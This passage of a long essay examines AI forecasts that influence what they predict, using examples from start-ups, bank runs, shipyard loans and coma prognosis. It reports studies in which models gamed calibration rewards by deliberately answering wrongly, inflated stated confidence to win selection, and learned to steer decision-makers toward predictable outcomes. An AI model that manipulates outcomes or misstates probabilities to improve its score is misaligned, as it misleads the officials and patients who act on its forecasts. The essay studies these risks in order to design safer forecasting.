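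Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the start-up receives. By Heitzig's formula, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would match the chance of success that results from announcing it. Announcing 50% would leave the start-up with a chance of about 42%, and if the forecaster then corrected its forecast to 42%, the chance would fall again. Repeated corrections would bring the forecast down to 10%. The 80% forecast is unstable, because corrections would also lead down to 10% from an announcement slightly below it, and up to 90% from one slightly above it.

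The two stable forecasts have the same expected accuracy. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says so, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%. A start-up with a 10% chance of success is therefore as predictable as one with a 90% chance. Some other feature of the system must determine which forecast it gives, and nothing in the founder's question does.

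Heitzig argues that the danger lies in the system's choice among forecasts. He considers the forecasts' influence harmless, or even their purpose, since people consult a forecaster because they want the answer to change what they do. But a capable system could come to choose forecasts that lead to outcomes it prefers, such as a world that is easier to predict. He would therefore remove the system's choice while still letting its forecasts influence people.

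The problem is rarer than the example might suggest. Two forecasts can both be self-consistent only if, somewhere between them, a change in the announced chance shifts the true chance by at least as much. Few forecasts influence public opinion that strongly. But a ministry that has fixed a threshold for its loans gives the forecaster that much influence, because an answer of 51% then has a very different effect from one of 49%.

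### Fixing the answer by a rule

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, built by a rule that people set in advance. The rule starts with the probability of the event if the system declined to answer, which is 40% for the start-up. The system then works out what the probability would be if the founder and her investors heard "40%", and adds the result to the set. It repeats this for every combination of values collected so far until no new values appear. A reader can then act on any part of the finished set, and the resulting probability will still lie inside it. A theorem about ordered collections shows that a smallest set of this kind always exists, so the system has nothing to select. If the announcement doesn't affect the event, the set contains only a single ordinary probability.

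In the start-up example, Heitzig assumes that vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chances back towards their baseline of 40%. The smallest set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, and would be hard to explain. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the baseline is below the point at which optimism becomes self-reinforcing, so a start-up that could have had a 90% chance gets a gloomy report.

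He offers two variations. One requires the set to include every self-consistent forecast, which for the start-up means reporting 10% to 90%. The founder would learn that her prospects depend heavily on what people believe about them, but such a wide range would be little help to an official deciding whether to approve a loan. The other variation allows only unbroken intervals. If people's reactions are smoother than the founder's, the interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated corrections would reach from there. With the start-up's figures, that would be 10% to 40%.

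The rule also needs the whole reaction function, which seems the more serious difficulty. The forecaster has to know what would follow from every answer it might give, but it can observe only what followed from the answer it gave. Heitzig lists this as an open question and proposes that one component estimate people's reactions, trained only for accuracy, while a separate procedure applies the rule. But estimates for answers that were never announced can't be checked against outcomes. A system with a preference about the start-up could skew those estimates, and the rule would then produce a biased set.

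### When a wrong forecast earns the best score

So far the forecaster has chosen only among correct answers. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a forecaster takes its own influence into account, the forecast with the best expected score is usually not self-consistent.

Suppose a forecaster is predicting whether depositors will start a run on a bank, and the reaction function is f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. There is a 10% chance of a run even if the forecaster rules one out, and each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast raises the true chance by eight. The only self-consistent forecast is 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

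| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The one correct forecast gets the worst score of all. To see why, we can split the expected score into two parts:

expected Brier score = f(p) × (1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

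The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. A forecast of 50% is exactly right, but the event is a coin toss, so the score is 0.25 + 0. A forecast of 100% is ten points too high, but it makes a run 90% likely, so the score is 0.09 + 0.01. When a forecast has no influence on the event, the first part is fixed, and the forecaster can improve its score only by being honest. Here it can also improve its score by making the event more predictable, and it does equally well by causing the run or by calming the depositors.

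Much weaker influence also distorts the forecast, though by less. With f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, raising the forecast from 0% to 100% raises the true chance by only 20 points. The self-consistent forecast is 75%, with an expected score of 0.188. Announcing 83% would improve the score slightly, to 0.183, although the event would then happen only 77% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. They also show that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reaction functions, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulation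 used simple linear worlds and a forecaster that knew its own influence exactly, so we can't use this figure to estimate the errors of real systems.

Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. For questions with two outcomes, someone who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can provably design a rule under which the best-scoring report is as close to the truth as desired. But the rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a human expert millions of dollars for a good forecast near two-thirds and a few cents for one near one-half. Every rule with this guarantee is provably uneven in a similar way. Such a rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest forecast when several are self-consistent. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows with the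 forecaster's influence.

A model that its developers repeatedly refit behaves quite differently. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect what they predict, describes a loop in which developers fit a model, its use changes the world, and they refit it to the latest outcomes as though the model had not influenced them. If the bank forecast starts at 90%, the true chance of a run is 82%, so the next forecast is 82%, which makes the true chance about 76%. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 50%, so after ten rounds the forecast is about 54%. For the start-up, the same process would end at 10% or 90%, depending on where it began. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system built this way could be safer, because it wouldn't choose between self-consistent forecasts in pursuit of any goal.

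Most medical risk scores belong with these refitted models. The bank example therefore directly supports the second view, because under the same reaction function a refitted model ends up at 50%, while a system that uses its own influence to optimize its score ends up at 0% or 100%.

Refitting a model does not always lead to a stable forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, the patients get the care and only 20% die. If developers refit it to predict 20%, the patients lose the care and 90% die. No forecast matches the death rate that results from it. But a forecaster that optimized its score would announce exactly 70%, the closest it can come to 90% without triggering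 the care. Nine in ten of these patients would then die, and the forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.13, compared with 0.65 for announcing 90% (lower is better).

### Asking about each option separately

One response is to ask for conditional forecasts, which give a separate answer for each possible decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* when this makes a correct answer possible again. In their example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and the distancing prevents the cases. Any unconditional forecast then makes itself wrong, but the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. If a forecast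 about the shipyard leaks and its best welders leave, separate forecasts for "loan" and "no loan" don't remove the problem.

Even when correct answers exist, ordinary scoring may not encourage the forecaster to give them. The ministry will either make the loan or not, so it can score only one of the two forecasts. Suppose a forecaster truthfully reports that the yard has a 60% chance of survival with the loan and 5% without. The ministry lends, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead claims that the yard would have only a 4% chance with the loan, the ministry won't lend, and the false forecast will never be tested. The yard will almost certainly close, and the correct forecast of 5% will earn an expected score of about 0.05. Hudson reports a general result of this kind from 2010 by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. If a single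 forecaster is scored by a rule that treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker who always picks the option with the best forecast can't rely on getting the best option.

This makes it less likely that a ministry could avoid trouble by asking what difference its money would make, as the cancer centre example gave reason to hope. That question is still better than asking who will do well, but a forecaster that optimizes its score may have an incentive to answer it falsely, which the cancer centre's formula could never have had.

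Hudson's solution is to make two forecasters compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus its rival's, so the two results always sum to zero. For each option, the ministry believes the more favourable forecast, then picks the option that looks best. Suppose one forecaster claims a 4% chance with the loan while the other truthfully says 60%. The ministry believes the 60% and lends. The false forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.55 and the true one 0.24, so the first forecaster loses 0.31 points and its rival gains them. If both give the false 4%, neither gains, but either could by switching to the truth. Steering the ministry towards a predictable option earns no reward either, because it would improve both forecasters' accuracy equally and the gains would cancel.

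Hudson proves that, when both forecasters know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the best option. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this, and he concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. Real forecasters have different information and make mistakes, and Hudson leaves this case to further work. A ministry's two competing systems might also be built on the same language model, and they could then share an error that competition would not expose.

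As an alternative, Boeken and colleagues describe tying the forecaster's score to how much the decision-maker values the outcome. That would also address van Amsterdam and colleagues' worry that a correct forecast can be harmful. But the ministry would have to state exactly how much it values each outcome, and few ministries could do that for a shipyard and the town around it.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts without any strategy

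If a forecaster causes trouble by considering its own influence, developers might try to build one that doesn't. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call such a system "consequence-blind" and think it would be ideal for safety, but they know of no reliable way to train one. Records of past events contain no cases in which the forecaster's own answer changed the outcome. Two systems could therefore learn equally well from the same records but behave quite differently once people acted on their answers.

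A forecaster can also be wrong because it ignores its own influence. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) reports an experiment with 26 imaginary companies, in which published profit forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 without a forecast, a system that ignores its influence forecasts 6, and the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

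Rubi and Johannes also explain how a system could arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without modelling itself. They imagine two companies that each ask their own AI system about the price of semiconductors. Each system forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer, but allows for people reading the other's. If people's reaction to one forecast would make it wrong, the other system corrects for that reaction, the first corrects for the new forecast, and the revisions stop only at a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. With the bank's reaction function, their forecasts would move from 90% to 82%, then 76%, and eventually 50%, as the refitted model's did. Such chains are plausible because many AI forecasters already consult market prices and other published forecasts.

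In this case no system picks the outcome, so the second view is somewhat weaker. Two forecasters could lower a start-up's chances to 10% because their corrections led there, much as the cancer centre's model kept forecasting deaths that the centre's own policy had caused.

Steering can also begin without a system that reasons about its influence. Hudson lists four ways it could arise. A system might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might learn only from past events and then generalize in an unforeseen way when its answers start to affect events. Developers might build it by a method other than the usual gradual adjustment of a model's parameters. Or developers and customers might keep whichever systems score best.

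The last of these seems the most likely to affect a ministry. Suppose it tries one supplier's forecaster for a year and another's the next, on questions that all behave like the bank run. The first reports 50% and scores 0.25 on average. The second tends to give extreme answers and scores 0.10. The ministry renews the second contract, and other suppliers notice that extreme forecasts sell. Over time the market would select for forecasts that push events to extremes, even if no system had inferred that it had influence.

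### What experiments have found

There seems to be no published case of an AI forecaster choosing between self-fulfilling answers to a real policy question. Several experiments approximate parts of the problem, but what we can learn from them varies a good deal.

The clearest evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour comes from Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. When the reward depended only on the Brier score of that confidence, a model could get a near-perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting almost no confidence. One model learned to do this. It answered 95% of easy mathematics problems correctly when rewarded for correct answers, but about 0.03% when rewarded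 only on the Brier score.

A milder version of the reward had a more selective effect. Tan and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and doubled the Brier penalty, which in theory makes it worthwhile to give up on any question with less than a 50% chance of success. On a set of reading questions with some of the source material removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, which suggests that it gave up more often when it was less likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves, for a whole family of scores, that a different balance of rewards removes this incentive.

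As the theory predicts, these models made an outcome easier to forecast and scored better as a result. But the outcome was their own answer, so they controlled it completely, and they had a great many graded attempts in which to learn to do this. A forecaster could control a shipyard's fate only by influencing a minister, and each result would take three years to arrive.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would misreport a probability to influence someone else's decision. Several models each proposed a piece of work, and a coordinator selected the proposals with the highest stated confidence. The researchers held each model's proposal and evidence fixed and asked for its confidence again under different payoffs. When told that selection would benefit them, the models raised their stated confidence by an average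 of 22 percentage points, and 96% of those that could cross the cutoff for selection by exaggerating did so. When the researchers added a Brier penalty for inaccuracy, the average increase fell to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff.

The penalty is weak near a cutoff because it grows with the square of the exaggeration. A model that believes 48% but must report 50% to be selected loses only 0.0004, and it gains the full benefit of selection. Ministries often use thresholds to make decisions, so the same arithmetic would apply to a forecaster that benefited more from one decision than another. However, the prompts spelled out the payoffs, and the models gained from being selected, not from making an event more predictable. The experiment shows that language models will misstate a probability when given a reason to, but not that they find such reasons for themselves.

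Hudson's own experiments come closest to the minister's situation. Simulated forecasters predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker chose one of the actions. Forecasters with ordinary training became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, because they learned to steer the choice towards predictable results. The decision-maker's gains levelled off early. With zero-sum training, the forecasts stayed accurate and the gains continued, and the same training could undo steering that a model had already learned. But Hudson deliberately let the training process adjust the forecasts according to their effect on the decision, which developers don't do when they train only on past events. The result shows that forecasters learn to steer when developers train them to, even by mistake.

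*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) suggests caution about simple fixes. It examined systems that can improve their results either by predicting users better or by changing which users they have. It found that changing the training method could expose an incentive that previously had no effect. The countermeasure it tested worked in simple test environments but not in a simulation of content recommendation.

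Experiments with people suggest that the influence is real but modest. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a five-round game in which an AI predicted which of two options each player would choose. The AI followed a fixed policy, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because players shifted towards its predictions. The effect is noticeable, given that the AI started at little better than chance, but it is far weaker than in the bank example. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might well have concluded that the AI was getting better.

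A more direct test would not be hard to run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a language model that its users will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking what experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. For comparison, the tester asks again after telling the model that users will ignore its answer. A stronger bias towards simple experiments with predictable results in the first case would suggest that the model was using its influence. A ministry could test its own forecaster the same way before relying on it, by asking about the shipyard once with the loan rule in the question and once without. A large gap between the two forecasts would show that the ministry's own rule affected the forecast, but it would not prove that the system was steering, since an honest forecaster should also allow for the loan.

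These experiments make strategic forecasting a credible risk when developers reward a system for its effect on outcomes, or when customers choose it for its record on decisions it influenced. They give little reason to think that a typical AI forecaster of 2026 already forecasts strategically.

People behave strategically in medicine too. Doctors have sometimes overstated how ill a patient was to move them up a transplant waiting list. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives similar examples from other fields, such as borrowers who rearrange their finances to score better on a credit model. These people manipulate what goes into the formula, but the formula still gives the same output for the same input. A hospital that suspects cheating can compare the reported figures with the laboratory's. An AI forecaster could favour one answer over another even when every input is genuine, and the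 ministry would then have nothing comparable to check.

However, much medical prognosis doesn't come from a formula. A doctor who tells a family that a patient in a coma has little chance of recovery can usually foresee what they will decide, and could make the forecast more pessimistic if she thought it kinder to stop treatment. She resembles the capable AI forecaster more than the risk score does. The second view is right to distinguish a fixed calculation from a judgment that can take its own effects into account, but medical prognosis includes both.

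## Whether wrong forecasts can be noticed once someone has acted on them

Most forecasting errors become apparent with time, but once Hans, the fictional coma patient, had died, no later event could show his doctors whether he would have woken up.

Mertens and colleagues trace what happens after each kind of prognosis to work out when doctors can discover a mistake. Good and poor prognoses both predict how the patient will do if treatment continues.

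| Prognosis | Decision | With continued treatment, the patient would | What doctors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Withdraw treatment | Recover | Death |
| Poor | Withdraw treatment | Do badly | Death |
| Good | Continue treatment | Recover | Recovery |
| Good | Continue treatment | Do badly | Death or severe disability |

After a good prognosis, doctors see whether the patient recovers, so they find out if they were too hopeful. When they give a poor prognosis and withdraw treatment, they see a death whether or not the prognosis was right. If they withdraw treatment from 100 such patients, they will record about 100 deaths, whether 2 of those patients could have recovered or 40.

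The errors doctors do see are painful. A patient may survive in a condition that neither he nor his family would have accepted, and the staff who had been hopeful will want to avoid a repeat. Doctors get no similar reminder of the patients who might have woken up. Mertens and colleagues worry that this imbalance will gradually make doctors more pessimistic, especially since people already tend to care more about avoiding a great harm than securing a comparable benefit. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

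Doctors could check their poor prognoses by continuing treatment, but this would expose patients to the outcome that withdrawing treatment is meant to spare them. Researchers have therefore looked for patients whom doctors kept treating for other reasons.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 adults at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and had no treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, ranging from no symptoms to moderate disability. Another 43 had died, and the remaining 25 had more severe disabilities.

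Because 33 patients had good outcomes, the researchers could look for false positives, which are test results that wrongly predicted a poor outcome. The table shows how many of these patients had an unfavourable result on each test. The totals differ because not every patient had every test.

| Unfavourable result | In the first week | By day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils and corneas do not respond (absent brainstem reflexes) | 5 of 29 | 1 of 33 |
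| Severely abnormal electrical activity in the brain (EEG) | 2 of 19 | 0 of 20 |
| No response in the cortex when a nerve in the arm is stimulated | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| High blood level of an enzyme released by injured nerve cells | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

Guidelines advise doctors to combine several tests, and the combinations were more accurate. In the first week, only one patient who later did well had two unfavourable results, for the reflexes and the EEG, and by the second week neither result was unfavourable. If a hospital had withdrawn treatment because of those results, the patient would have died and the prognosis would have looked correct. By day 14, 16 patients had two or more unfavourable results, and none of them had a good outcome. The timing matters because, according to Goetze and colleagues, most withdrawals happen between about the third and tenth days.

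Finding no good outcomes among only 16 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate of good outcomes of up to about one in five. By day 14, the combined tests had identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly. Doctors and families also knew the test results, so a poor prognosis could still have influenced care after the first four weeks. Goetze and colleagues did not systematically record causes of death or later decisions to limit treatment, and they accept that some self-fulfilling deaths may remain in their data.

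The largest difficulty is that Goetze and colleagues left out 39 patients, about a quarter of those who met the main entry criteria, because doctors had withdrawn treatment early. If many of them could have recovered, the tests would look better in the remaining 101 than they really are. The researchers therefore compared the two groups. Nearly half of the excluded patients with a nerve-stimulation result had no response in the cortex, compared with 7% of the patients who did badly under continued treatment and none of those who did well. A statistical model based on the 101 patients gave 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. The other three had serious illnesses besides the brain injury. The model gave one of them, a 36-year-old, only a 20% chance of a poor outcome.

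This makes it less likely that doctors gave up on many patients who resembled the ones who recovered. But the comparison relies on the same kinds of test that may have misled the doctors. If the tests misled doctors about one unusual type of patient, and doctors always withdrew treatment from those patients early, the 101 would include none of them. The model would then repeat the doctors' mistake with high confidence.

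### What happens where withdrawal is rare

Larger comparisons are possible because practice differs between countries. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started with 497 patients from two international trials. Doctors had waited more than 72 hours, then withdrawn treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The researchers matched as many of these patients as possible with patients from a Korean registry and an Italian study, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, using factors such as age, the circumstances of the cardiac arrest and the number of unfavourable test results.

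Among patients with two or more unfavourable results, they found 133 Korean matches and 69 Italian ones. Nobody in this part of the study had a good outcome after six months, whether or not treatment had continued. However, 20 of the Korean patients and 17 of the Italians were alive with severe disabilities, while all of their matches in the trials had died. Withdrawing treatment therefore seems not to have affected whether a prediction of poor recovery came true, but it sometimes made a prediction of death come true.

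The results are quite different when patients with one unfavourable test result or none are included. Only 1 of 298 patients whose treatment stopped had a good outcome, compared with 55 of their 298 Korean matches. In the Italian comparison, 43 of the 166 patients who stayed on treatment had a good outcome. All of these good outcomes occurred in people whose tests had left the prognosis uncertain. Lagebrant and colleagues made an exploratory estimate that up to 18% of such patients might have had a good outcome if treatment had not been withdrawn.

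That figure could be too high. A doctor at the bedside notices things that a matching formula leaves out, and may have had good reasons to stop treating one patient but not another with the same test results. The hospitals also differed in other ways. Mertens and colleagues, who recommend this kind of research, warn that places where withdrawal is uncommon may have fewer resources, weaker intensive care or a habit of ending resuscitation sooner.

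A hospital that watched only its overall recovery rate would almost certainly miss even a loss of this size. When Lagebrant and colleagues matched trial patients in general, including those whose treatment was never withdrawn, with the Korean and Italian groups, 31 to 32% had a good outcome both in the trials and in those groups. But only about 190 of the 497 patients whose treatment was withdrawn had an uncertain prognosis. If 18% of those 190 could have done well, that is about 35 people, or little more than 1% of the 2,768 eligible trial patients.

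Researchers can still compare similar patients who received different treatment, because practice varies both between and within countries. *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* describes a hospital in Seoul that allows withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment only for organ donation, although Korean law has permitted it more widely since 2018. None of the patients in its 2024–2025 study had treatment withdrawn. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury and found that decisions varied with the patient's age, race and insurance, the family's wishes and the hospital, as well as the prognosis. Researchers have to make these comparisons carefully, because a factor such as age affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's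 chance of recovery.

A single hospital can sometimes partly check whether its forecasts were wrong. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) reports that doctors at a Berlin hospital continued treating some patients despite poor test results. These patients left intensive care still in a coma or unresponsive, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. This is reassuring about the hospital's full procedure, which combined several tests and usually waited at least a week, but less so about any one test. A 67-year-old woman had a favourable outcome despite an almost flat EEG more than four days after her sedation had ended.

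### Asking experts who might have lived

After doctors withdraw treatment, researchers can ask other doctors what would have happened otherwise. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, did this for 1,431 patients at one American centre who had died after withdrawal, organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four specialists, drawn from a panel of 38, reviewed each case on a video call. Each specialist then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

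In 913 cases (64%), at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 227 cases (16%) all of them did. The 64% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it depends on a low threshold and on the most hopeful specialist in each group. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in 203 cases, and all of them did in only 18. The typical estimate was below 1%.

It is hard to know how far to trust these estimates. The researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the specialists usually rated them more likely than not to recover. But the specialists saw those patients' records up to discharge, when signs of recovery may have been obvious. For the patients who had died, the specialists knew about the death, and nobody could check whether the patients would have recovered with continued life support. Elmer and colleagues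 also point out that the specialists had gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawing life support hid the same errors.

Researchers could instead assume nothing about whether the patients who died could have recovered. The share of good outcomes at the centre was 26%, but it would have been 86% if all 1,431 could have recovered. That range is too wide to evaluate a test, so researchers need either a comparison group or someone's judgment.

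Together, these studies suggest that hidden errors are rare when several different tests agree and doctors have waited long enough to repeat them. Errors seem more common when doctors act on mixed evidence. A 15% forecast for a shipyard is closer to these uncertain cases, because it rests on judgments about managers, customers and interest rates, and nobody has established which combinations of evidence reliably show that a yard cannot be saved.

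### The shipyard in the same table

The ministry's question about the yard has the same form as the doctor's, because the forecast is about what will happen if the yard gets the loan. Suppose the minister refuses the loan if the forecast is 15% and grants it if the forecast is 60%.

| Forecast with the loan | Decision | What officials see after three years | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
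| 15% | Refuse | The yard has closed | Whether the loan would have saved it |
| 15% | Refuse | The yard is open | Whether the loan would have made it stronger |
| 60% | Lend | The yard has closed | Whether the forecast was too high or the yard was unlucky |
| 60% | Lend | The yard is open | Whether it needed the loan |

One yard's outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, so suppose the ministry has forecasts of how likely each of 40 yards is to survive with a loan. It lends to the 20 yards given a 60% chance and refuses the 20 given a 15% chance. If the 60% forecasts are sound, about 12 of the yards that receive loans should survive. If only five do, officials will notice that the forecasts were too high. Nearly all the refused yards close. Loans would have saved about three of them if the 15% forecasts were right, and about ten if the true chance was 50%, but the ministry's records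 would look the same in either case.

So far this matches the case of the coma patients, including the likely effect on officials. A yard that fails after receiving public money leads to hearings and newspaper stories, but one that closed without a loan and could have survived with one is harder to identify. So a ministry may become more pessimistic without anyone deciding that it should.

The last row has no real equivalent in intensive care. Doctors know that a patient who depends on a ventilator will almost certainly die without it, so they can credit the treatment when the patient recovers. Nobody can be that sure a shipyard would fail without a loan. If the yard survives, the forecast that it had a 60% chance with the loan looks reasonable, but the money may have made no difference. A second forecast, for the yard without the loan, wouldn't settle this, because officials could never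 check it once the ministry had made the loan.

A favorable forecast is harder to check for a shipyard than for a coma patient. A hopeful prognosis may lead staff to try harder, but it doesn't repair a damaged brain. If the ministry lends to a shipyard because of a hopeful forecast, banks may extend their own credit and customers may stop looking elsewhere. The 60% forecast could then come true mostly because people believed it, and officials would take its success as evidence that the forecaster understood the yard.

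Results also take longer than in medicine and are easier to dispute. Goetze and colleagues assessed their patients after a year on a standard scale of disability, and at most of the hospitals the assessors did not know the test results. Three years after a loan to a shipyard, the minister may have left, the price of steel may have doubled, and a yard that has stopped building ships but still repairs fishing boats could count as a success or a failure. Supporters and opponents of the loan will each have an explanation ready, and they may hardly discuss the forecast.

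### Where a ministry can see more than a hospital

In some respects, though, the ministry is better placed than the hospital to notice a wrong forecast, as the second row of the shipyard table shows. Firms often survive a refused loan. If eight of the 20 refused yards were still building ships three years later, officials would have good reason to think that the 15% forecast had been too low, unless the loans would somehow have harmed the yards. The hospital's records of withdrawals contain almost no such evidence, because patients rarely survive the withdrawal of a treatment that keeps them alive.

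Other people can also act against the forecast. After the minister refuses to help, a private buyer might take over the yard because its own analysts think the prospects are good. This is roughly like moving the patient to a hospital that continues treatment. If the yard then thrives, the ministry has some evidence that the forecast was wrong, although the yard might still have failed if its old owner had received a loan, since the new owner may have better managers. Investors can also express disagreement with the forecast by trading the yard's bonds, and the ministry can compare the bond prices with the forecast long before three years have passed.

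Shipyards abroad can serve the same purpose as the Korean and Italian patients. If a neighbouring country rescues nearly every yard that asks, officials can ask the same AI forecaster about those yards before the results are known, then check how often its pessimistic forecasts were wrong. This is probably the most useful idea for a ministry in the coma research, because a ministry that refuses a loan can't see how the yard would have done with one. The method has the same weakness as the medical version, because a government that rescues nearly every yard may also give them naval contracts, and the yards would then do better than they would at home with the loan alone.

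These comparisons require people to make different decisions about similar cases. Korean and Italian doctors continued treatment whatever the tests showed, mainly because of law or custom. Errors in one hospital's preferred test are also easier to find when other hospitals use different tests. But if many ministries, banks and buyers consulted the same AI forecaster, or several built on the same language model, they might all turn down the same yards. Nobody would then lend to a yard whose forecast was too pessimistic, and the mistake would be as hard to notice as when doctors stop treating a coma patient who could have recovered.

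The ministry can also wait before deciding, as some doctors do. In the German study, the share of good-outcome patients with misleading reflexes fell from 17% in the first week to 3% by day 14. A small loan that keeps the yard open for three months would give officials time to see whether an expected order arrives and then ask for a new forecast. The loan costs money and could itself change the yard's prospects, but it lets officials postpone a decision that a refusal would make final.

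### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

In the cases so far, acting on a pessimistic forecast made it come true. But many warnings are meant to help people prevent the predicted outcome. When a hospital alarm signals that a patient is about to deteriorate, the staff are supposed to prevent it, and if they succeed, the alarm looks mistaken.

Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of ten regions an 80% chance that influenza will overwhelm its hospitals unless the ministry starts an emergency vaccination campaign. The ministry vaccinates everywhere, and hospitals are overwhelmed in only one region. The campaign spared about seven regions if the forecasts were right, but achieved nothing if the true chance was only 10%. The result is compatible with both possibilities, just as 100 deaths after treatment is withdrawn are compatible with very different numbers of mistaken prognoses.

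Doctors may trust prognoses too much because withdrawing treatment makes wrong ones look right. Officials, however, may stop listening to warnings that look wrong only because the response to them succeeded. Taxpayers can see what the vaccines cost but not the hospital admissions they prevented. A minister who has been mocked for a campaign that seemed unnecessary might well wait for more evidence next time.

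The same forecast can lead one minister to give up and another to step in. A forecaster's record can therefore include wrong forecasts that came true because officials gave up, and right warnings that didn't come true because officials stepped in. Averaging the two together could make the forecaster look reasonably accurate by accident. Officials would have to note what each forecast led people to do in order to interpret the record. For example, one forecast was that more than 300,000 Somalis would leave their homes within three months. If fewer left, the forecast might have been too high, or aid might have reached people in time.

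A wrong warning can be easier to notice than a wrong poor prognosis, because people often respond to warnings unevenly. If two of the ten regions had run short of vaccine, officials could have looked at those regions' hospitals for some indication of what the others had avoided. The comparison would be imperfect, since regions that run short of vaccine may also have weaker hospitals. It also helps to ask for the forecast in two parts, such as "80% without a campaign and 10% with one". A quiet winter after a campaign couldn't refute that forecast, but officials would at least know which half of it they had tested.

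### When the forecaster has many followers

A forecast can also bring about what it predicts and later defeat itself, which is easiest to see in financial markets. Suppose lenders are funding ten shipbuilding projects with expected returns of 12%, 11% and so on down to 3%, an average of 7.5%. A forecaster whom most lenders follow announces that shipbuilding will return 7.5%, which is too little for the risk. Lenders pull out and the shipbuilders' share prices fall, so anyone who checks that month will conclude that the forecaster was right to be pessimistic.

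But if the remaining lenders can tell good projects from bad ones, they will drop the worst first. The five best projects return 10% on average. Someone who checks a few years later will find that shipbuilding did considerably better than the forecast of 7.5%, even though that forecast would have been exactly right if it had come from an unknown forecaster and no lender had acted on it.

An AI forecaster can earn its reputation on questions where few people act on its answers, so the results are a fair test of its accuracy. As ministries and investors start to follow its forecasts, their reactions increasingly affect the results. Its later record is therefore harder to interpret, at a time when more people rely on it.

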